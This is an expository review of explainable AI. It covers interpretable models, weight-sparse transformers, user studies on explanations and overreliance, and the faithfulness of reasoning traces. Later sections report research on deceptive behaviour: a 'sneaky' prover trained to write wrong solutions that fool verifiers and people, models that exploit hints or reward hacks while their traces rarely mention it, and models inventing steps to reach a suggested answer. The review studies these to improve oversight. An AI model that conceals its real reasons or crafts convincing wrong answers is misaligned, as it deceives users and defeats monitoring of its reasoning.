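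Eisenberg and colleagues found that, on four large collections of datasets, the explainable boosting machine was 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, a network already trained to make predictions from tables. But they gave each model at most 1,600 training cases, while the heart study used about 265,000. A network that has already learned from other tables probably has its biggest advantage when there is little new data.

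How much performance is lost also depends on how readable the model has to be. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 40 datasets. Explainable boosting machines performed about as well as the black boxes, but two smaller models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower on average. A person can read a boosting machine with dozens of curves one curve at a time, but nobody could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, so it fails one of Lipton's tests.

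Eisenberg and colleagues narrowed the gap with TabICLv2 to between 0.3 and 1.6 points by combining the two approaches. For each new case, their method uses the network to find up to 400 similar past cases, then fits a weighted sum that makes the prediction. A bank could tell the applicant exactly how much late payments contributed to that sum, but not why the network matched the applicant with those past borrowers, so some of the method's accuracy still depends on a part that nobody can interpret.

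### Images, language and general-purpose models

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin separates noisy problems, such as predicting crime or loan defaults, from problems where the input settles the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. The second kind doesn't have, say, 30% unavoidable error, so a more complicated model can keep improving long after a simple one, such as a short list of rules, has stopped. She accepts that this is why enormous networks dominate both vision and language.

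Loan data also has columns that a loan officer can interpret, such as "three late payments", but nobody can interpret the brightness of a single pixel. A network has to build its own features from thousands of pixels, and a short rule about raw pixels would be no easier to understand than a list of weights.

Noise can't fully explain this. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, which is often very uncertain. "She opened the" could continue with "door", "letter" or "meeting". Large networks still do far better than small ones, because much of language is predictable, including grammar, facts and the course of an argument. So even on a noisy problem, a simple model can match a complicated one only if it can capture most of what is predictable.

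It is also unclear what L(f) should measure for a general-purpose model. The bank cares about one kind of error on one kind of case, but a language model translates, writes programs and answers medical questions. A simple replacement would need to be nearly as good at all of these.

Even image classifiers can be made partly readable. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from the training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. They are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A birdwatcher can see which throat the network used for comparison, but not why it judged the two throats alike, because a deep network still calculates the similarity.

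### Language models with most of their connections removed

OpenAI has measured how much performance a language model loses when the whole model is made easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit was connected to few others.

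The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. The remaining parts, called a circuit, were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double, and its circuit had nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark and another registers which type it is. A later part of the network finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when the researchers disabled everything else, but it did badly when they disabled only the circuit.

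This explanation is unusually complete and faithful, but it covers a very small skill. It also took a researcher about a day to work out each of the three circuits the team studied in detail, even though the team had chosen circuits that looked simple.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading systems. Making them bigger improved both their ability and their readability, but the team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can make sense of many of the nonzero weights one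 at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. This makes sparse models more useful to study but doesn't reduce the computing they need.

Researchers can still learn about ordinary networks from sparse ones. One sparse model was given the task of ending a list in a program with either one closing bracket or two. Its circuit marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but in 100 pieces only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would leave out the second closing bracket in a very long list. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

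### When understanding makes a system better

Rudin came to interpretability through a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, which she worked on from 2007, and not through concerns about fairness or the right to an explanation. The team used records dating back to the nineteenth century and notes typed by dispatchers. On the same data, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions. This improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm would have.

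The story is convincing and closely resembles the pneumonia case, but nobody ran the same project with a black box for comparison. Engineers might have found some of the errors by looking at the data or a network's worst predictions. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), Cinà, Röber and colleagues claim more broadly that developers discard the vast majority of medical models before the test phase because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. They give no figures. If they are even roughly right, explanation saves a great deal of testing, though it may also lead doctors to reject a few models that were surprising but correct.

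In all these cases, people use the explanation to improve the model. A language model can also use something like an explanation itself. It produces text in small pieces, with a limited amount of computation for each. When asked for 47 × 86, it has to find the answer within that limit. If it first writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, it only has to read those numbers back and add them to get 4,042. The written steps give it extra computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results.

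Users first got this benefit through prompting. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) credits Wei and colleagues with showing in 2022 that models become more accurate when prompted to write out their steps. Developers then began to train models to do this without a special prompt, rewarding them for correct final answers. The resulting reasoning models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and are now the usual design for difficult problems.

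Ferrucci, who holds that explaining is part of intelligence, might see this as support. But a trace can help the model without being intelligible to people, just as scratch paper can help a student even if the teacher can't read it. Even a readable trace may not faithfully report how the model reached its answer.

### Paying for solutions that people can check

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its written solutions looked quite unlike human ones, and people with limited time found them hard to judge.

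The team tried to fix this with a game between two language models. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover plays one of two roles:

- In the helpful role, it earns a reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier.
- In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for an incorrect solution that convinces the verifier.

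The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, trained the prover against it, and repeated the process. Over these rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a judge. The helpful prover became more accurate than at the start, but never as accurate as the model trained only to get right answers. The researchers call this gap in accuracy a "legibility tax".

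However, people also got worse at judging the game's sneaky solutions, because the prover had learned to make subtler mistakes. Those mistakes are useful for training a verifier, but the same procedure can produce a model that is good at fooling people. The method also relied on problems with known answers, whereas people most need to check a model's work when they don't know the answer.

Kirchner and colleagues wanted legible solutions, which let a reader confirm that an answer is right, however the model found it. Such a solution is not quite an explanation of the model, because an accurate explanation of the model's reasoning may still leave the reader unsure whether the reasoning was sound. The team considers correctness more important than understanding when the stakes are high, so Norvig or LeCun could want legible solutions without changing their minds about explainability.

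GPT-6 Astra's reasoning trace is harder to monitor, which may be a sign of the same problem in leading models. This is weaker evidence about the cause than the 2024 experiment, since each new model differs from the last in many ways besides how much it trained on right answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which may matter more in the long run. Developers got readable traces while giving up almost nothing, because models needed to write in order to think. As models need this less, keeping the traces readable will depend on whether developers are willing to give something up for it.

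### Choosing for a particular task

It would be sensible for the bank to fit a good readable model first and keep the deep network only if it is clearly better. Rudin suggests that the law could require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Such a rule would take an honest developer little work, and would show whether choosing a readable model means giving up any accuracy.

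If explainability does reduce accuracy, the size of the loss matters. Suppose the network makes the right decision on 1% more of the bank's 10,000 applicants a year. The bank might accept 100 extra mistakes a year in exchange for a model that its staff can check and correct. A hospital choosing between two models that detect cancer might not accept a similar loss. Cinà and colleagues think people should decide this case by case, which seems right for data in tables, where both kinds of model are usually available. A hospital with only a few hundred past cases should expect to lose more accuracy with the readable model than a national survey would suggest.

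For reading scans, translating or writing software, developers usually have no model that people can fully understand. They can make a model partly explainable, for example by having it compare a scan with known images or produce a solution that a person can check, and may lose little performance. Rebuilding a leading language model so that people could follow all of it would make it so much less capable that no company is likely to do it.

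A readable model is most likely to improve performance when the data are messy and experts know what the data should show, as with New York's power engineers or the doctors who noticed the asthma rule. When the data are clean, the task is fixed and nobody has relevant knowledge to add, a readable model gives people little to correct. Written reasoning improves performance on a different kind of task, one with several steps that a model can't complete in a single pass, even if nobody reads the reasoning.

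## Do explanations help the people who use AI?

A loan officer might ask for an explanation of the network's 40%, feel more confident once she has it, and still approve the same bad loans. Wanting an explanation, feeling confident and deciding well are different things, and researchers have measured all three. An explanation that raises confidence without improving decisions can do harm by encouraging overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

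### What users ask for

The classic evidence that people want explanations comes from the years after MYCIN, a medical program that could justify its questions. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer system that gives clinical advice, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). (MYCIN's team later recalled a survey of 200, presumably this one.) The ability to explain its decisions came first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an error in planning treatment came 13th, at −0.25, and never making a wrong diagnosis came 14th, at −0.45.

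These answers don't show that doctors cared more about explanations than about accuracy. Both statements about accuracy set perfection as the requirement, and a doctor can reject that requirement and still want a system to be right as often as possible. Nobody asked the physicians to choose between a system that explains itself and one that makes fewer mistakes, which is the choice Hinton posed with his AI surgeon. The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford doctors who returned the questionnaire, out of 149 who received it.

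Teach and Shortliffe advised developers to build systems that justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms. Such explanations would probably get more doctors to use a system, but they're good for patients only if they're less persuasive when the advice is bad.

Users of language models also seem to want more than a bare answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 American adults a language model's answers to factual questions. When a correct answer came without an explanation, participants said 71% of the time that they would probably ask a follow-up question. With an explanation, this fell to 28%. For wrong answers, it fell from 65% to 28%. So the explanations satisfied people whether or not the answer was correct.

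### People who could see the formula

Before language models became common, experimenters usually gave people a prediction from a specialised model and varied what they showed alongside it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw the formula behind them. The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

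People who saw the simple formula got better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, far too much for a one-bedroom apartment. Anyone who could see the formula could have worked this out, yet in three of the four experiments, people who saw a formula corrected the overestimate less than people who saw only the prediction.

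This didn't happen in the experiment where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In another experiment, the formula made no significant difference for participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself.

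The formula did help the researchers, who noticed its high price for a bathroom and designed an apartment that the model would misprice. They were looking for a fault, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment, so the experiment also supports giving explanations to developers.

### Why agreeing more can look like deciding better

An explanation can raise a user's accuracy without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones, if it reassures her enough that she overrules an accurate AI less often. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, so a user who accepts every answer gets 90 right. If she instead overrules 20 answers at random, on average she changes 18 right answers to wrong and 2 wrong answers to right, which leaves 74 right. If a reassuring explanation halves the number she overrules, she changes 9 right answers to wrong and 1 wrong answer to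 right, which leaves 82 right.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies in favour of explanations, the AI was more accurate alone than the people it helped. In one of them, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

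Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people when the AI is about as accurate as they are. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. People who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer, reached 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

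On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer raised participants' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, these explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes. People's opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to its value. On the law questions, 63% of participants who saw one kind of expert-written explanation found the AI useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

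### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors might do better than online volunteers, since they know what a sensible reason looks like. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then received predictions from ordinary models and from models the researchers had deliberately biased, and about half the clinicians also received explanations.

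| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The model's explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced it. Its heatmap highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

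With the biased models, explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, a difference that could easily be chance. The study was too small to rule out a real benefit, since the margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

Cinà and colleagues, who defend explainability in medicine, accept that explanations of single images are hard to use. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, a doctor can't tell whether the model recognised the kidney or reacted to something else in the same place. They expect explanations to work better for health records, where each entry has a clear meaning. A doctor who learns that a prediction rests on a patient's weight and blood sugar can consider whether that makes sense. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain the Michigan result,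 because a doctor can doubt a pneumonia diagnosis based on bones without knowing what the model recognised in the image. Cinà and colleagues also recommend training for users, and point out that nobody proposes abolishing statistical tests even though researchers often misuse them.

Heatmap-style explanations may add little even when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

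### The record up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

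People and AI together beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same design, an AI that was right 73% of the time helped people identify birds. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When an equally accurate AI helped people spot fake hotel reviews, their score rose from 55% to 69%, still below the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

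Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. That is probably right for the kinds of explanation in these experiments. But a result that averages over heatmaps, highlighted words and written arguments could hide differences between them, with some explanations helping and others doing harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to find out. About 85% of the comparisons also involved choosing from a fixed set of options, unlike much of what people now do with language models, such as drafting a report.

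### Longer answers, surer readers

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, though the explanations may not be faithful.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from three models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. People who read the models' usual explanations gave a correct answer a higher estimate than a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability, most of which the explanations didn't convey to readers.

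The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words, while the shortest responses had about 9 words and gave only the model's confidence in its answer. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

Changing the wording of answers worked better. When an answer began with "I am not sure", people trusted it less. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, people would be much better at judging its reliability. However, people's own answers to the questions would be no more accurate, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted.

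### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues asked whether other features of an answer might make people more careful. They chose difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and made half of the AI's answers wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

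| What participants saw | Participants correct when the AI was right | Participants correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as a useful aid should. But adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the protection against wrong answers.

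The best design depends on how often the AI errs. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, sources alone would give better results than an explanation alone when the AI is right less than about 75% of the time, and an explanation would do better above that. The reason is again that people agree with the AI more often when they see an explanation. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the table implies that people with explanations would be right 72% of the time, which is still less than the 90% they would get by accepting every answer.

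Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of person who clicks. The gap also overstates how much sources help with real systems, because Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were real and relevant, and language models have sometimes cited sources that don't exist.

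A few of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The answer about Brazil was yes, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. This difference rests on only three questions, so the questions themselves may account for part of it. It is more striking that people agreed with most of the wrong answers even when the explanation contained a contradiction.

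### Radiologists who could follow the reasoning

The most encouraging recent result comes from a study of experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in the form of a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis.

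Part of this advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning, although this restriction also removed many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

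They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses don't clearly support this. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of those that came with little or no explanation. The reasoning apparently didn't help them catch more mistakes, but it didn't lead them to accept many more either, unlike the explanations that Kim and colleagues showed to the general public. Radiologists did worse with the list of five, adopting its first suggestion at least 63% of the time when it was wrong.

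### The cost of checking

People may ignore explanations because reading them carefully takes more effort than it saves. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that an explanation can reduce overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task oneself.

Suppose a letting agent needs to know the notice period in a long lease, which takes her 10 minutes to find herself (all figures here are invented). An AI answers at once but is wrong one time in ten, and a wrong answer takes her an hour to put right afterwards. If she accepts every answer without checking it, she spends an average of 6 minutes per lease fixing mistakes, which is less than the 10 minutes she would spend finding the notice period herself.

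An explanation that names the relevant clause lets her check the answer in 2 minutes. One time in ten she finds that the answer is wrong and spends another 10 minutes searching, so the average is 2 + 1 = 3 minutes. A long explanation of how such leases usually work is harder to compare with the document. If checking then takes 8 minutes, the average is 9.

| What the agent does | Average cost if a mistake takes 1 hour to fix | Average cost if a mistake takes 5 hours to fix |
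|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer unread | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Does the work herself | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Checks an explanation that names the clause | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Checks a long general explanation | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |

Checking the long explanation is quicker than doing the work herself, but if a mistake would waste an hour, she still does better to accept the answer without checking. If a mistake would waste five hours, the check is worthwhile. Checking an explanation therefore has to take less time than doing the work, and also less time than she would expect to lose by accepting the answer unchecked.

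The table is based on the assumption that a check catches every mistake. If the 2-minute check caught only half of them, she would lose an average of 5.5 minutes, including the check itself, when a missed mistake would lose her an hour. That is hardly better than not checking. If a missed mistake would lose her five hours, the average would be 17.5 minutes, and she should do the work herself.

This account fits several of the experiments. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who clicked on sources spent about a minute longer on each question, and everyone received the same $3.75, so most had little reason to click. Bansal and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, but they needed only about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighted words could save them very little work.

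It doesn't explain the law questions, which took about a minute each and which people were also paid to get right. One of the researchers had written a short supporting argument for each wrong option that might need one. Kim and colleagues similarly prompted ChatGPT to argue for wrong answers, and it did. If the argument for a wrong answer can be as convincing as the argument for a right one, a careful reader gains little from reading it. The clause number helps the letting agent because the agent can check whether clause 14 gives a notice period of three months.

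### When an explanation is a service

The same explanation can help with one question and only reassure on another. Suppose the bank's network tells the loan officer that three late payments added 17 points to an applicant's risk. This helps her catch mistakes in the record, because she can quickly check the file to see whether the applicant really paid late three times. If two of the payments belong to someone else with the same name, she can correct the record and run the network again.

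She can't check whether 17 points is a sensible amount for three late payments, because she has nothing to compare it with. The figure may still make her more comfortable with the 40%. When an AI is much better than its user, that reassurance can raise accuracy by discouraging her from overriding it. Telling her how often the AI is right on such cases would give her a better reason not to override it, and would also warn her about the cases where it does badly.

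People who know the subject can check many more of an AI's explanations. A radiologist can compare a step in the AI's reasoning with the scan, while a lay reader can judge little more than how well the explanation reads. Engineers can go further and run the model again to test a suspicion. According to Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, a 2020 study of 20 organisations found that most of their explanation tools were for internal use by engineers, who relied on them as "sanity checks" and to find accidental patterns in the data. The organisations struggled to provide explanations to users, partly because of privacy and the need for good information in real time.

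Users can still catch faults that engineers have missed. Cinà and colleagues suggest that a clinician who sees an odd explanation for one patient can report it, which may reveal a problem that affects many others. A bank could help its officers catch faults by having them record their own view of an application before they see the network's output, and by warning them when an applicant is unlike those in the training data. Both measures are cheap, and versions of both worked in the apartment experiments.

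## Do explanations report the real reasons?

When an explanation cites three late payments, the bank can confirm from its file that they happened, but not that they influenced the network's decision. If the payments had no influence, the explanation will mislead an engineer looking for a fault and an applicant who spends a year paying on time to improve their chances.

People misreport their reasons too, which is why Norvig and Hinton both brought up human explanations when they questioned the demand for explainable machines.

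### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment they ran in a shop, presented as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and when asked directly whether it might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

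Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out a plausible cause, not by observing what went on in their heads. Such an explanation will be right when the real cause is also an obvious one, but not when it is something odd, such as the chosen item's position in a row.

The experiment shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which people it influenced. Without any such effect, about 13 of the 52 would still have picked the right-hand pair, so some of the denials were presumably true. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that sceptics confuse a decision with its psychological causes, and that introspection is only supposed to reveal the decision process. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing why the right-hand pair seemed better. This may defend introspection, but it doesn't help an auditor,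 who wants to know the causes.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Judges and loan officers give reasons, but nobody asks them to describe the brain activity behind a decision. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they think it should be the kind people give one another, in terms of beliefs, aims and reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of understanding a system the intentional stance. In the case of the bank's network, the bank would tell the applicant which facts counted and what change would have altered the outcome, without describing the layers and weights.

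Hill rejects this reasoning in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* and divides it into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want more transparency from AI. The second premise looks weaker. If a bank can find out more about its network than about its loan officers, the officers' opacity is no reason to stop examining the network.

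The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard for algorithms on similar grounds. They argue that decisions with serious consequences should be as transparent as people can reasonably make them, and that engineers can often learn more about the design of an algorithm than anyone can about a brain. Engineers can also change the design, which makes them more responsible for what the algorithm does.

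Günther and Kasirzadeh use the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. The aircraft's stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. In intentional-stance terms, the system "believed" that the aircraft was pointing too high. That description is accurate, but preventing another crash requires knowing about the reliance on one sensor. They add that some networks rely on combinations of pixels that match no ordinary idea, so an explanation in terms of beliefs may be impossible, or only a rough approximation.

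The crash is a good argument for giving design details to engineers and investigators, but a weaker one for giving them to a loan applicant. The kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues describe would mostly answer the applicant's questions, provided it was true.

A better reason to be stricter with machines is probably that their explanations are easier to check. Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the effect of position from 52 people who each chose once, and they could not rerun any of those choices. But an engineer can give a network the same case twice and change only one thing.

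### Changing one thing at a time

As a basic test of faithfulness, an engineer can change a factor, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that factor.

Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's income. An engineer changes only the postcode, and the model now recommends approval. If she gets the same result whenever she repeats the test, the postcode made a difference and the explanation left it out. She can also test the stated reason by raising the income. If the model still recommends refusal, income may have been irrelevant, or income and debts may each have been enough for refusal, in which case changing either one alone would make no difference.

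When a separate method produces the explanation, researchers can also test it by changing the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. By the end, the networks had lost everything they had learned, so a map of their reasons should have looked completely different.

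Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, kept producing the same maps. GradCAM passed the test, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training set and had to guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

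Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a neural network. People may have believed the maps because they would expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's result depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed, and its maps picked out the right object. So its maps sometimes do depend on what the network has learned. But the method can also produce a convincing map when the network has learned nothing, and a doctor looking at one scan can't tell whether that has happened. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a map is faithful, since a map could change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

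### Hints that models used without saying so

A language model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT), looks more promising, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it. Many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used traces also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

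In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' reasoning traces mention hints that change their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A, a tag containing the answer, or code that appeared to show how the test was marked. They then measured how often the trace mentioned the hint when a model switched to the hinted answer. If a model switches on 40 questions and the trace mentions the hint on 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

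*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and describes a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights.

| Model | How often the trace mentioned a hint that had changed the answer |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic's test) | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Anthropic's test) | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash (Young's lowest) | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (Young's highest) | 89.9% |

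The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. It also depended on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between Young's highest and lowest rates is too wide for the choice of classifier to explain.

Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. This search is crude, since a response can mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer. Still, a user who reads only the final answer apparently misses most of what the trace reveals.

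Chen and colleagues found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This is more worrying than the headline rates because it resembles reward hacking, which developers particularly want to catch.

Traces can also be unfaithful when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes asking models a question such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, the same question with X and Y swapped. A model may answer yes to both and give a different argument each time, which suggests that it settled on yes before it had any argument. Models trained to reason at length did better, but not perfectly.

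### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint tests infer a model's reasons from its behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic instead compared a model's explanations with its computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

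One process estimates the sum while another works out its last digit exactly. If, for example, the first narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second found that it ends in 5, the answer could only be 95. But when someone asks the model how it got 95, its explanation is the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. Nisbett and Wilson thought something similar about their shoppers. In both cases, the explanation describes how someone might plausibly have arrived at the answer.

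Other traces from Claude models were sometimes more accurate. When a model had to find the square root of 0.64, its trace included finding the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step inside the network. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its trace described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. When they gave the model a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to the suggested answer.

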